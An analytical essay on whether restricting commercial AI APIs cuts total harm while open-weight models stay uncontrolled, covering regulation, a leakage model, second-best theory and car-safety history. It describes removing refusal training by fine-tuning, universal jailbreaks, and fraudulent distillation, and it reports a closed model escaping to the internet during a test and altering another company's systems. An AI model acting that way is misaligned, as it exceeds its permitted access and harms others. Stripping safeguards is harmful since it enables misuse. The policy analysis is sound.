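# Does Restricting Commercial AI Access Reduce Total Harm When Open-Weight Models Stay Uncontrolled?

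## Commercial APIs, open weights and the rules that reach them

A company that has trained a large AI model can give others access to it by two main routes. It can keep the model on its own or a partner's servers and sell access through a commercial API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model. Anthropic sells access to Claude through an API, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are best known for their open-weight models.

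Safeguards (measures that prevent or detect harmful use) work much better on the API route than on a downloaded copy, and some of the newest rules apply only to the API route. This is an example of partial governance, in which rules or safeguards restrict one route (the covered route) but not another (the uncovered route).

People disagree about whether restricting commercial models does any good while open-weight models stay uncontrolled. Critics argue that the restrictions inconvenience honest customers and stop nobody, because anyone turned away by a company's filter can download an open model and ask again. Supporters argue that the restrictions still reduce misuse, because many would-be misusers are unskilled or half-hearted and will give up when a commercial model refuses, even if more determined people switch to an open one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International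 AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, partly support both sides. They write that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern.

### From an account to a downloaded file

To use a model through an API, a person opens an account and usually supplies a means of payment. Each request goes to the provider's servers, where a filter may screen it before it reaches the model. The provider has trained the model to refuse certain requests, and a second filter may check its answers. The provider can also keep records and search them for patterns across weeks of requests or clusters of accounts. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) lists account creation, payment signals, the use of proxies and query patterns among the signs an API owner can watch long before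 any regulator could. Stout also cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic detected the accounts, but only after many of these exchanges had taken place.

Running a downloaded copy involves none of this. The user downloads the files, typically from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and runs the model on a machine at home, at work or in a rented data centre. The prompts need not leave that machine. The developer has no account or log to check and may never learn that the copy exists. Legitimate users value this because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they can keep sensitive data off other companies' servers and fine-tune the model (continue its training on new examples) to handle a minority language or medical notes. Fine-tuning can also change which requests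 the model refuses.

There are several levels of access between these two cases. Bengio and colleagues rank access from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, training data and code are all public without restrictions on use. In between, in order of increasing openness, are app-only access, API access, APIs that let customers fine-tune, and downloadable weights. Customers with fine-tuning access can change a closed model's behaviour, although the altered version stays on the provider's servers. Open-weight models can also be offered through an API. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, publishes the weights of its GLM-5.2 and also runs a hosted service for it, where it can add whatever safeguards it chooses. The safeguards a user encounters therefore depend at least as much on how they access a model as on which model they use.

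Weights can also get out without the developer publishing them. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without any of the provider's controls. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Which safeguards survive publication

| Safeguard | On a commercial API | On a downloaded copy |
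|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works, though users find ways past it | Comes with the download; the user can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The provider can run them on every exchange | Present only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
| Monitoring | The provider can see prompts, accounts and patterns | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The provider can cut a user off, who may return under another name | No account exists to ban |
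| Patches | The provider updates the model for everyone at once | Users can ignore the update and keep the old copy |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Hosting sites can delist the model; existing copies keep working |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Works | Stays in effect unless someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Testing before release | Can lead to later fixes | Has to catch the problem before publication |

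Unlike the other safeguards in the table, refusal training is part of the weights and travels with them, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that in some cases this takes only minutes. He describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model, whose guardrails had been removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration shows that the model no longer refused the request, but not whether its answer would have been useful in a laboratory. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

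Some open models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military or criminal uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in ability at such tasks. The comparison covers only one open model and one closed model, and Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, so the gap in refusals reflects a developer's choice as well as whether the model is open or closed.

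Closed models also have weaknesses. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its refusals on many different requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web, the difference is that a closed laboratory can then patch its model, while nobody can recall published weights. Removing weights from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub still helps a little. Bengio and colleagues call it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, even though a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

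An open-weight model has a filter only if whoever runs it installs one. The French company Mistral offers Shieldstral, a small downloadable model that checks text and pictures against rules written in ordinary language, The Next Web reported. A hospital or bank that runs an open model could install it for its own users, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to do so.

This leaves the measures that a developer takes before publication. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI used similar techniques for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in 2025, and reported that even versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Özcan and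 colleagues describe other methods that they consider early-stage: training that makes a model resist tampering, encryption of its parameters so that only key-holders can modify it, and "unlearning", which tries to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. Licence terms offer even weaker protection. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

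### Which rules cover which route

The newest federal scheme in the United States appears to cover models offered through an API but not open-weight models. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which does not mention open weights, the White House told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in these provisions authorises mandatory licensing.

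The exemption was part of the original framework, which the White House has not made public. Officials briefed AI companies on it on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on those meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials also told the companies that they were considering whether to add open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reach the frontier.

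Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents about the framework. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in early November. As of the start of December 2026, the exemption is the last arrangement anyone has described in detail, and the reports of a plan to narrow it date from August.

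MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only for closed models, because companies that decline face the threat of export controls. The Commerce Department had used such controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for some weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The framework has little influence over Chinese developers because it relies on cooperation. The policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was never meant to deal with Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

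The European Union's AI Act covers both commercial APIs and open-weight models, but it exempts some open models from part of its requirements. Article 53 obliges every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model has public weights and a free and open-source licence. A model whose licence restricts use can lose this exemption, so not every open-weight model is exempt. The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act as adopted presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Article 55 then requires the provider to test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious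 incidents and keep the model secure, however it releases the model. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine providers from August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Even with the same duties as API providers, a provider of open weights cannot monitor what people do with downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, takes this into account. For open models, it emphasizes safeguards before release, documentation and telling downstream users about the risks.

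California and New York place duties on the developers of frontier models, whether they offer a model through an API or publish its weights. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that both states had passed laws on frontier models while Congress was discussing a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In California, a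 developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes both downloads and API access. A large company therefore cannot avoid its duties by publishing its weights, although a laboratory below the revenue threshold can be exempt from publishing a framework however it releases its models.

China, where many of the leading open models come from, has rules for generative AI services that apply to both open and closed models. They deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. A Chinese open model can therefore comply with Chinese law and reach an American user without any government having required a test for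 those dangers.

### Where the parties would put the controls

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government's review to cover open weights too. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but argues that the reasons for supervising closed models also apply to open ones. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta now plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from testing because of how it will be distributed.

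MacCarthy rejects the common objection that such testing would be pointless because bad actors will use a modified copy. People can also defeat the safety features of closed models, MacCarthy argues, through fine-tuning or distillation (training another model on the closed model's outputs), and nobody takes this as a reason to leave those features out. MacCarthy would make it illegal to distribute a model that fails review. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would restrict only people who obey the law. MacCarthy responds that a ban could be enforced through hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and through the cloud companies whose computers most people would need to run a large model. This would still leave facilities beyond the reach of US law, so MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China, with access to the American market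 as leverage.

Kristian Stout, writing on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, would leave the weights alone and police what people do with access to models. Stout argues that the companies providing access are often the "least-cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. The argument was prompted by Kimi K3, a model that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of building by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Stout notes that the alleged conduct involves fraudulent use of an API and the use of export-controlled chips, and that a ban on open weights would address neither.

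Stout argues that putting Moonshot on the government's export blacklist would not stop an American from downloading its model, because the list restricts exports to a company and freely published software mostly falls outside the export rules. Emergency economic powers exempt informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout considers measures against services and transactions more likely to survive in court. Stout also counts open models as part of the defence, since a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and wants regulators to preserve a mix of open and proprietary models.

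Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose letting developers publish a model more openly when tests give stronger evidence that it is safe, instead of treating release as a choice between open and closed. Most models could stay freely downloadable. A model above a set danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without access to its weights. National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

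Their case rests partly on how uneven companies' voluntary precautions have been. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek offered R1 for download with minimal constraints. An updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but they take the contrast as a sign that one company's caution cannot protect anyone if another company publishes a similar model. They also accept that future models may be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

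## How harm adds up across routes

Critics who say that one company's caution protects nobody assume that the people it turns away go on to do as much harm elsewhere. A small accounting model makes this assumption explicit. The model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature. It describes a rule that covers commercial APIs but not open-weight models, and it uses six quantities:

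- *C* is the harm people do through the covered route before the rule.
- *O* is the harm people do through the uncovered route before the rule.
- *e* is the share of *C* that the rule blocks.
- *d* is the share of the blocked harm whose authors switch to the uncovered route.
- *r* is the harm those people do after switching, relative to what they did before.
- *S* is the net total of all other side effects, counted as harm, such as security work that a filter blocks by mistake. It is negative if the side effects are good on balance.

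The rule removes *eC* of harm from the covered route, and *eC* × *dr* of it comes back on the uncovered one. So:

change in total harm = −*eC*(1 − *dr*) + *S*

The product *dr* is the leakage, the share of the prevented harm that reappears elsewhere.

Suppose *C* is 100 and *O* is 50, so the total is 150. The rule blocks 60% of the harm on the API and has no side effects. If the people behind half of the blocked harm switch to open models (*d* = 0.5) and then do 80% as much harm as before (*r* = 0.8), 60 units disappear from the API and 24 reappear on open models. The total falls to 114, and leakage is 40%. If instead the people behind 90% of the blocked harm switch and do 30% more harm than before (*d* = 0.9, *r* = 1.3), 70.2 units reappear. Leakage is 117%, and the total rises from 150 to 160.2.

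Without side effects, the rule leaves total harm unchanged when *dr* equals 1. Since *d* cannot exceed 1, total harm rises only if the people who switch do more harm than before or if the side effects are bad enough. This holds even if everyone switches. In the first example, side effects of 36 units would cancel the reduction in harm.

*O* does not appear in the formula. If people already do a great deal of harm with open models, a rule on APIs solves a smaller part of the problem, but it still prevents the same amount of harm. A critic who points to this existing harm therefore still has to show that the rule would send more people to open models.

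The model also weights people by the harm they do. If a filter turns away 100 people and the ten who switch were responsible for half of the harm, *d* is 0.5, even though only a tenth of the people switched. The size of *d* in practice has to be measured, and studies of car theft offer one comparison.

### Why switching changes how much harm a person does

People who switch to an open model may do less harm because the model is weaker. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. Running an open model can also take more effort. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models require substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. They conclude the risk from lower barriers to misuse is concentrated among well-resourced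 actors. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework together.

On the other hand, people who switch to open models may do more harm, because no provider can cut them off partway through and they can fine-tune the model for the task. Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious actors can also use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, so people who switch may learn something they can use against the restricted commercial models.

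Both *d* and *r* can rise over time as skilled people make things easier for everyone else. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. An ordinary user who cannot remove a model's safeguards can download a version whose safeguards a professional team has already removed.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, approach the same question from the opposite direction. Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, they ask when a company could weaken its safeguards without increasing misuse, given that an equally capable model with weak safeguards already exists. This would require leakage of 100%. They list three conditions:

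- Bad actors know about the other model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, since information about its dangerous abilities may not be public.
- Bad actors can switch to it easily. This is also questionable, especially for a move from a closed model to an open one.
- Bad actors gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models can have complementary strengths.

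If either of the first two conditions fails, *d* is below 1. If the third fails, someone who loses access to the commercial model can do less with the open model alone than with both, so *r* is below 1. Complete leakage is so an extreme case when the two models are equally capable, though losing monitoring can have the opposite effect.

### Small harms, rare catastrophes and determined attackers

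The formula fits best when harm consists of many separate incidents, such as scams or fake intimate images. Total harm is then the sum of the harm from each route. A rule that prevents an incident on one route spares a victim, whatever happens on the other.

Accidental harms add up in the same way, and safeguards against them push even fewer users to open models. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt to grow with the number of people exposed. People who receive bad health advice were not looking for it, so they have no reason to switch when a provider fixes the problem. A safeguard against such harms on a popular commercial service therefore keeps nearly all of its value even if every open model lacks one.

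For rare catastrophes, the relevant risk is the chance that at least one happens. Suppose that misuse of commercial models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and misuse of open models has an independent 3% chance. The chance that neither does is 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.06%, which leaves a combined risk of 4.94%. A rule that removed the commercial risk without shifting any of it to open models would cut this to 3%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from about 40% to about 26%. If half of the commercial risk moved to open models instead, the annual risk would be about 4%.

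The gain is smaller if the risks overlap. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that AI developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be dangerous, the others probably will too. If commercial models would cause a catastrophe only in years when open models would cause one anyway, the combined risk is 3%, the same as from open models alone. If the two never coincided, the combined risk would be 5%. A rule that eliminates the commercial risk therefore lowers the combined risk by between zero and two percentage points, depending on how much the two overlap.

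Overlap matters most when each risk is large. One commenter on the post imagines several developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first to succeed decides the outcome. With one developer the chance of disaster is 72%, a second raises it to 86.4%, and a third adds only 2.88 percentage points. Someone who believes the risks are this large should expect little from restricting one developer among many. When two independent risks are 2% and 3%, overlap makes the combined risk only 0.06 percentage points lower than their sum.

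Determined attackers are the hardest case for partial governance. Suppose a group will try every available model for help with a biological weapon, and will do 100 units of harm if it succeeds. If a commercial model and an open model can each provide the help, closing only one leaves the harm at 100, while closing both reduces it to zero. For this group, *d* and *r* are both 1.

This result depends on the open model being good enough for the task. If only the commercial model can help, restricting it prevents all of the harm until an open model is good enough too. The same safeguards can therefore be valuable against fraud, useless against a state hacking unit that already has an adequate open model, and decisive against a group that lacks one.

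### The theory of the second best

Economists have a general result about fixing one problem while another remains. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted 1973), Lipsey and Lancaster argued that authors in several fields had been rediscovering the same theorem without noticing. In a simple model, an economy works as well as it can when it meets a list of conditions, for example that every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If it cannot meet one of them, meeting all the others is not necessarily best, and can even be worse than leaving some of them unmet. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to baking a chocolate cake without chocolate, when it is better to buy a cake or bake something else than to follow the rest of the recipe.

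*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises the theory's original example. A small country produces one good and imports two others. It taxes both imports, so its people buy too much of the domestic good and too little of the imports. If the government could abolish both tariffs, it should. But suppose it can change only one. To make this concrete, say the country produces bread and the tariff on tea is fixed.

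The best tariff on the other import depends on how people use it. If it is milk, which people have with tea, the government should subsidise it, because cheap milk encourages people to buy the tea that the tariff discourages. If it is butter, which people eat with bread, the best tariff is higher than the one on tea. If it is a substitute for both bread and tea, the best tariff is between zero and the tariff on tea. Abolishing the tariff on the other import is not the best policy in any of these cases, although it would be if the government could abolish the tea tariff too.

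Another of Lipsey's examples is closer to partial governance of AI. Advisers tell a developing country to remove its "distorting" sugar subsidies. Subsidised American sugar then destroys the country's sugar industry, and its former workers remain unemployed. The country has corrected its own distortion, but production has moved to a country that still has a similar one.

The theorem shows that governing commercial APIs does not necessarily help just because an ideal policy would include it. Whether partial governance works depends on how the governed and ungoverned parts interact, which the accounting model represents as leakage. The theorem is compatible with any value of leakage, so it does not prove that partial governance fails.

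The economists Davis and Whinston pointed out in 1965 that the theorem does not apply when two parts of an economy do not affect each other, which corresponds to *d* = 0 in the accounting model. Lipsey agrees, but knows of few if any cases where anyone has shown this.

Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who do not know which way to depart from the ideal rule should stick to it. Ng assumed that each further step away from the rule does more damage than the last, so a step in the wrong direction would do more harm than a step in the right direction would do good. Lipsey replies that damage does not always grow this way. In a standard model it grows faster at first and then more slowly, and if the fixed distortion is large enough, Ng's argument reverses.

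Lipsey concludes that there are no general rules for piecemeal reform, and that good advice depends on evidence and judgement about the particular case. Giving such advice is easier when the goal is narrower than the welfare of a whole society and the main side effects can be measured, as when a government wants to cut a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost. Reducing a specific misuse of AI is also a narrow goal, but data on who switches to open-weight models and what they do next are much harder to collect than data on emissions.

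### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) assesses open models by their marginal risk, the extent to which they increase harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little marginal risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

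Their method has six steps. They tried it on two kinds of misuse, with the state of affairs in early 2024 as the main point of comparison:

| Step | Finding weaknesses in software | Making fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups or states look for weaknesses to exploit | Individuals or online groups make sexual images of acquaintances and public figures |
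| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one weakness while defenders must guard against all | People have long used Photoshop; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs, and defenders' use of the same tools | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
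| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Users fine-tune models to depict particular people, and non-experts can then use them; several incidents caused clear harm |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against it | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Stopping the spread of models that run on a phone is unrealistic; acting against specialised models and posted images is feasible |
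| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models already released, partly on small or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software weaknesses and considerable for intimate images. The first conclusion is out of date because it relied on the absence of known attacks when open models were much weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2 is now. The comparison of defences in steps 3 and 5 is still useful, because a more capable model also helps the people who repair software.

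They also used the six steps to examine seven earlier studies of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these studies could not show how much open models had added to the dangers, not that the dangers were imaginary. They acknowledge that the framework does not weigh risks against the benefits of releasing a model and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also does not get companies to coordinate their decisions.

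### A baseline that cuts both ways

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the status quo, such as releasing the model only through an API. They warn against assuming that an API-only release would be safe, since users can get past API safeguards too.

Each route can therefore serve as the baseline for the other. The two examples from the accounting model show what happens. Suppose that developers publish a stronger open model, which raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 and *r* from 0.8 to 1.3. To isolate the effect on displacement, assume that nobody switches unless an API turns them away, and that people already using open models do no more harm than before. Total harm is then:

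| | Weaker open model | Stronger open model |
|---|---|---|
| API without the rule | 150 | 150 |
| API with the rule | 114 | 160.2 |

The rule prevents 36 units of harm while the open model is weak but adds 10.2 units of harm once it is strong. A company can therefore cite the strong open model as a reason not to guard its API. The marginal risk of publishing the stronger model also depends on the API. It is zero if the API has no safeguards and 46.2 units if it does, because the release cancels the 36-unit reduction and adds the 10.2 units. A developer can therefore cite weakly guarded APIs as a reason to publish.

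Companies on both sides have adopted versions of this reasoning. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under its framework at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI could make a similar change only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI stayed more protective than the other developer. Microsoft compared its models with existing tools, including open-weight models.

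Tse and colleagues apply the same logic to open releases. They consider the added risk minimal if an open model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also base precautions on how the open model compares with the best closed models. An open model more capable than any closed one would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far below the frontier would need only light checks. As closed models advance, an open model of a given ability can therefore receive less scrutiny.

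If a determined attacker needs only one route, guarding the API or withholding the open model achieves nothing unless both are done. If the API provider and the open model's developer each reason that acting alone is useless, neither has a reason to act, even though doing both would prevent the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns of this outcome among companies, where each could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

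Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. The asbestos comparison is persuasive about responsibility, but it does not show that a safeguard prevents harm when an equally good alternative is freely available. A regulator has to determine whether it does before burdening legitimate users.

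Updating the baseline as new models are released creates another problem, because every new model can then look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, with a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, a developer using the latest model as the baseline reports a 5% increase every time, although the risk has grown by 63% in total. Chen and Alaga found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

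*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers this drift especially dangerous for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone. It recommends against letting developers justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests setting a fixed level of tolerable risk alongside the marginal comparison. A regulator could then use marginal risk to decide whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the fixed limit to decide whether the combined risk from all routes is too high.

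## Vehicle safety standards that applied only to new cars

In the 1960s the United States began regulating the design of new cars, but not the tens of millions already on the road. The results show what a partial rule can achieve when few people want to avoid it.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which became law in September 1966, required the Secretary of Transportation to set safety standards for motor vehicles. The Secretary delegated this work to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the agency started from 17 standards that the government had written in 1965 for the cars it bought. The first standards took effect on 1 January 1968.

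Each standard set a minimum performance in a defined test, such as the force a side door had to withstand, and manufacturers certified that their new cars met it. The standards required nothing of people who already owned a car, so older cars remained uncovered, as open-weight models would under restrictions on commercial AI access.

### Coverage through fleet turnover

A rule on new cars reaches the whole fleet eventually, because old cars wear out. Suppose that new cars are 30% safer than old ones and that owners replace 7% of the fleet each year. Deaths fall by 30% of 7%, or 2.1%, in the first year. After ten years 70% of the cars are new and deaths are 21% lower. The full 30% arrives after a little more than 14 years. This assumes that people drive old and new cars equally far, and that owners replace old cars as quickly as they would have without the rule. (Rules that make new cars dearer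 can keep old ones in use longer.)

The real transition was also slow. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) built an index of how dangerous the average vehicle on the road was for its occupants, with 1955 as 100. In 1975, seven years after the first standards, the index was still above 90, partly because so many pre-1968 cars were still in use. It reached 44 in 2012. That year, for the first time, every new car and light truck had electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to skid. Only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it, but Kahane estimates that it saved 1,362 lives that year.

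The fastest improvement came when states began to require people to wear seat belts in the mid-1980s. Millions of cars already had belts that nobody wore. Because the laws applied to drivers, they covered every car with belts, and older cars did not have to be replaced first. The estimated number of lives saved each year by safety equipment rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988.

### Estimating deaths that did not happen

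NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, about 40,000 of them in 2019. It values the total benefits at $17.3 trillion in 2019 dollars, against costs of roughly $1 trillion.

The journalist Christopher Jensen reported for the news organisation FairWarning that NHTSA acknowledges no database has enough information for an exact count of the deaths that safer cars have prevented. The agency instead starts with the people who did die and estimates how many more would have died in less safe cars.

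Kahane gives an example with three devices. Suppose that 381 drivers died in head-on and similar frontal collisions with other vehicles. All were wearing belts, in 1999 cars with air bags and steering columns designed to absorb an impact. Earlier studies had compared cars built just before and just after makers introduced each device, and had estimated how much each one reduced deaths in such crashes. The calculation removes the devices one at a time, starting with the newest:

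| Device removed | Reduction in deaths from having it | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 381 |
| Air bags | 25.3% | 381 ÷ 0.747 = 510 |
| Belts | 42% | 510 ÷ 0.58 = 879 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 12.1% | 879 ÷ 0.879 = 1,000 |

Together, the three devices therefore saved 619 drivers. The method counts each driver saved only once, because each study measured a device's additional effect in cars that already had the earlier devices. NHTSA applies the same steps to its national record of fatal crashes, which begins in 1975, and extends the results to earlier years.

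Kahane calls one part of this a leap of faith, because nobody can identify the 619 people and their existence is inferred from the 381 deaths. The model also assumes that without the devices people would have driven just as far and in the same way. If deaths had climbed towards 61,000 a year, as the model implies, voters might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing, and some people might have stayed at home on weekend nights, which would have prevented some of those deaths.

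The dollar figure depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), the study behind NHTSA's announcement, values a prevented death at about $11.3 million, most of which represents lost quality of life. The benefits from preventing economic losses alone, such as lost wages, medical care and property damage, come to $3.7 trillion, which is still about three and a half times the cost.

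### How much of the credit belongs to the rules

Simons and colleagues attribute 552,174 of the 860,000 lives saved, or 64%, to the standards, and the rest to equipment that carmakers fitted voluntarily. In its announcement based on their study, NHTSA credits the standards with saving all 860,000.

To separate a standard's effect from voluntary installation, they start with the share of new vehicles that had the device just before NHTSA proposed to require it. If that share was 30%, they count installation in 30% of new vehicles as voluntary in every later year and attribute anything above that to the standard. Once all new vehicles have the device, they attribute 70% of installations to the standard.

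This method can overstate the rules' effect, because voluntary use might have kept growing without them. For example, NHTSA never required rear-window defoggers, yet Kahane notes that the share of new American cars with one grew from 16% in 1973 to over 90% in 1992. If NHTSA had proposed a standard in 1973, the method would have attributed nearly all of that growth to it.

Publishing test results can also lead carmakers to improve their cars without a mandate. NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour and publishing the results in 1979. Cars from 1983 to 1986 did better in these tests, and their belted drivers were 20% less likely to die in a head-on collision with another car than drivers of cars from the previous four years. In a review of its own crash-test programme, which began in 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety likewise attributes improvements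 to both federal standards and consumer ratings.

There are also errors in the other direction. Simons and colleagues count devices introduced before a formal proposal as voluntary, but some makers may have been responding to rules they expected. Makers introduced several devices between 1965 and 1967, when the government had already written standards for its own purchases and Congress was preparing the Act or had just passed it.

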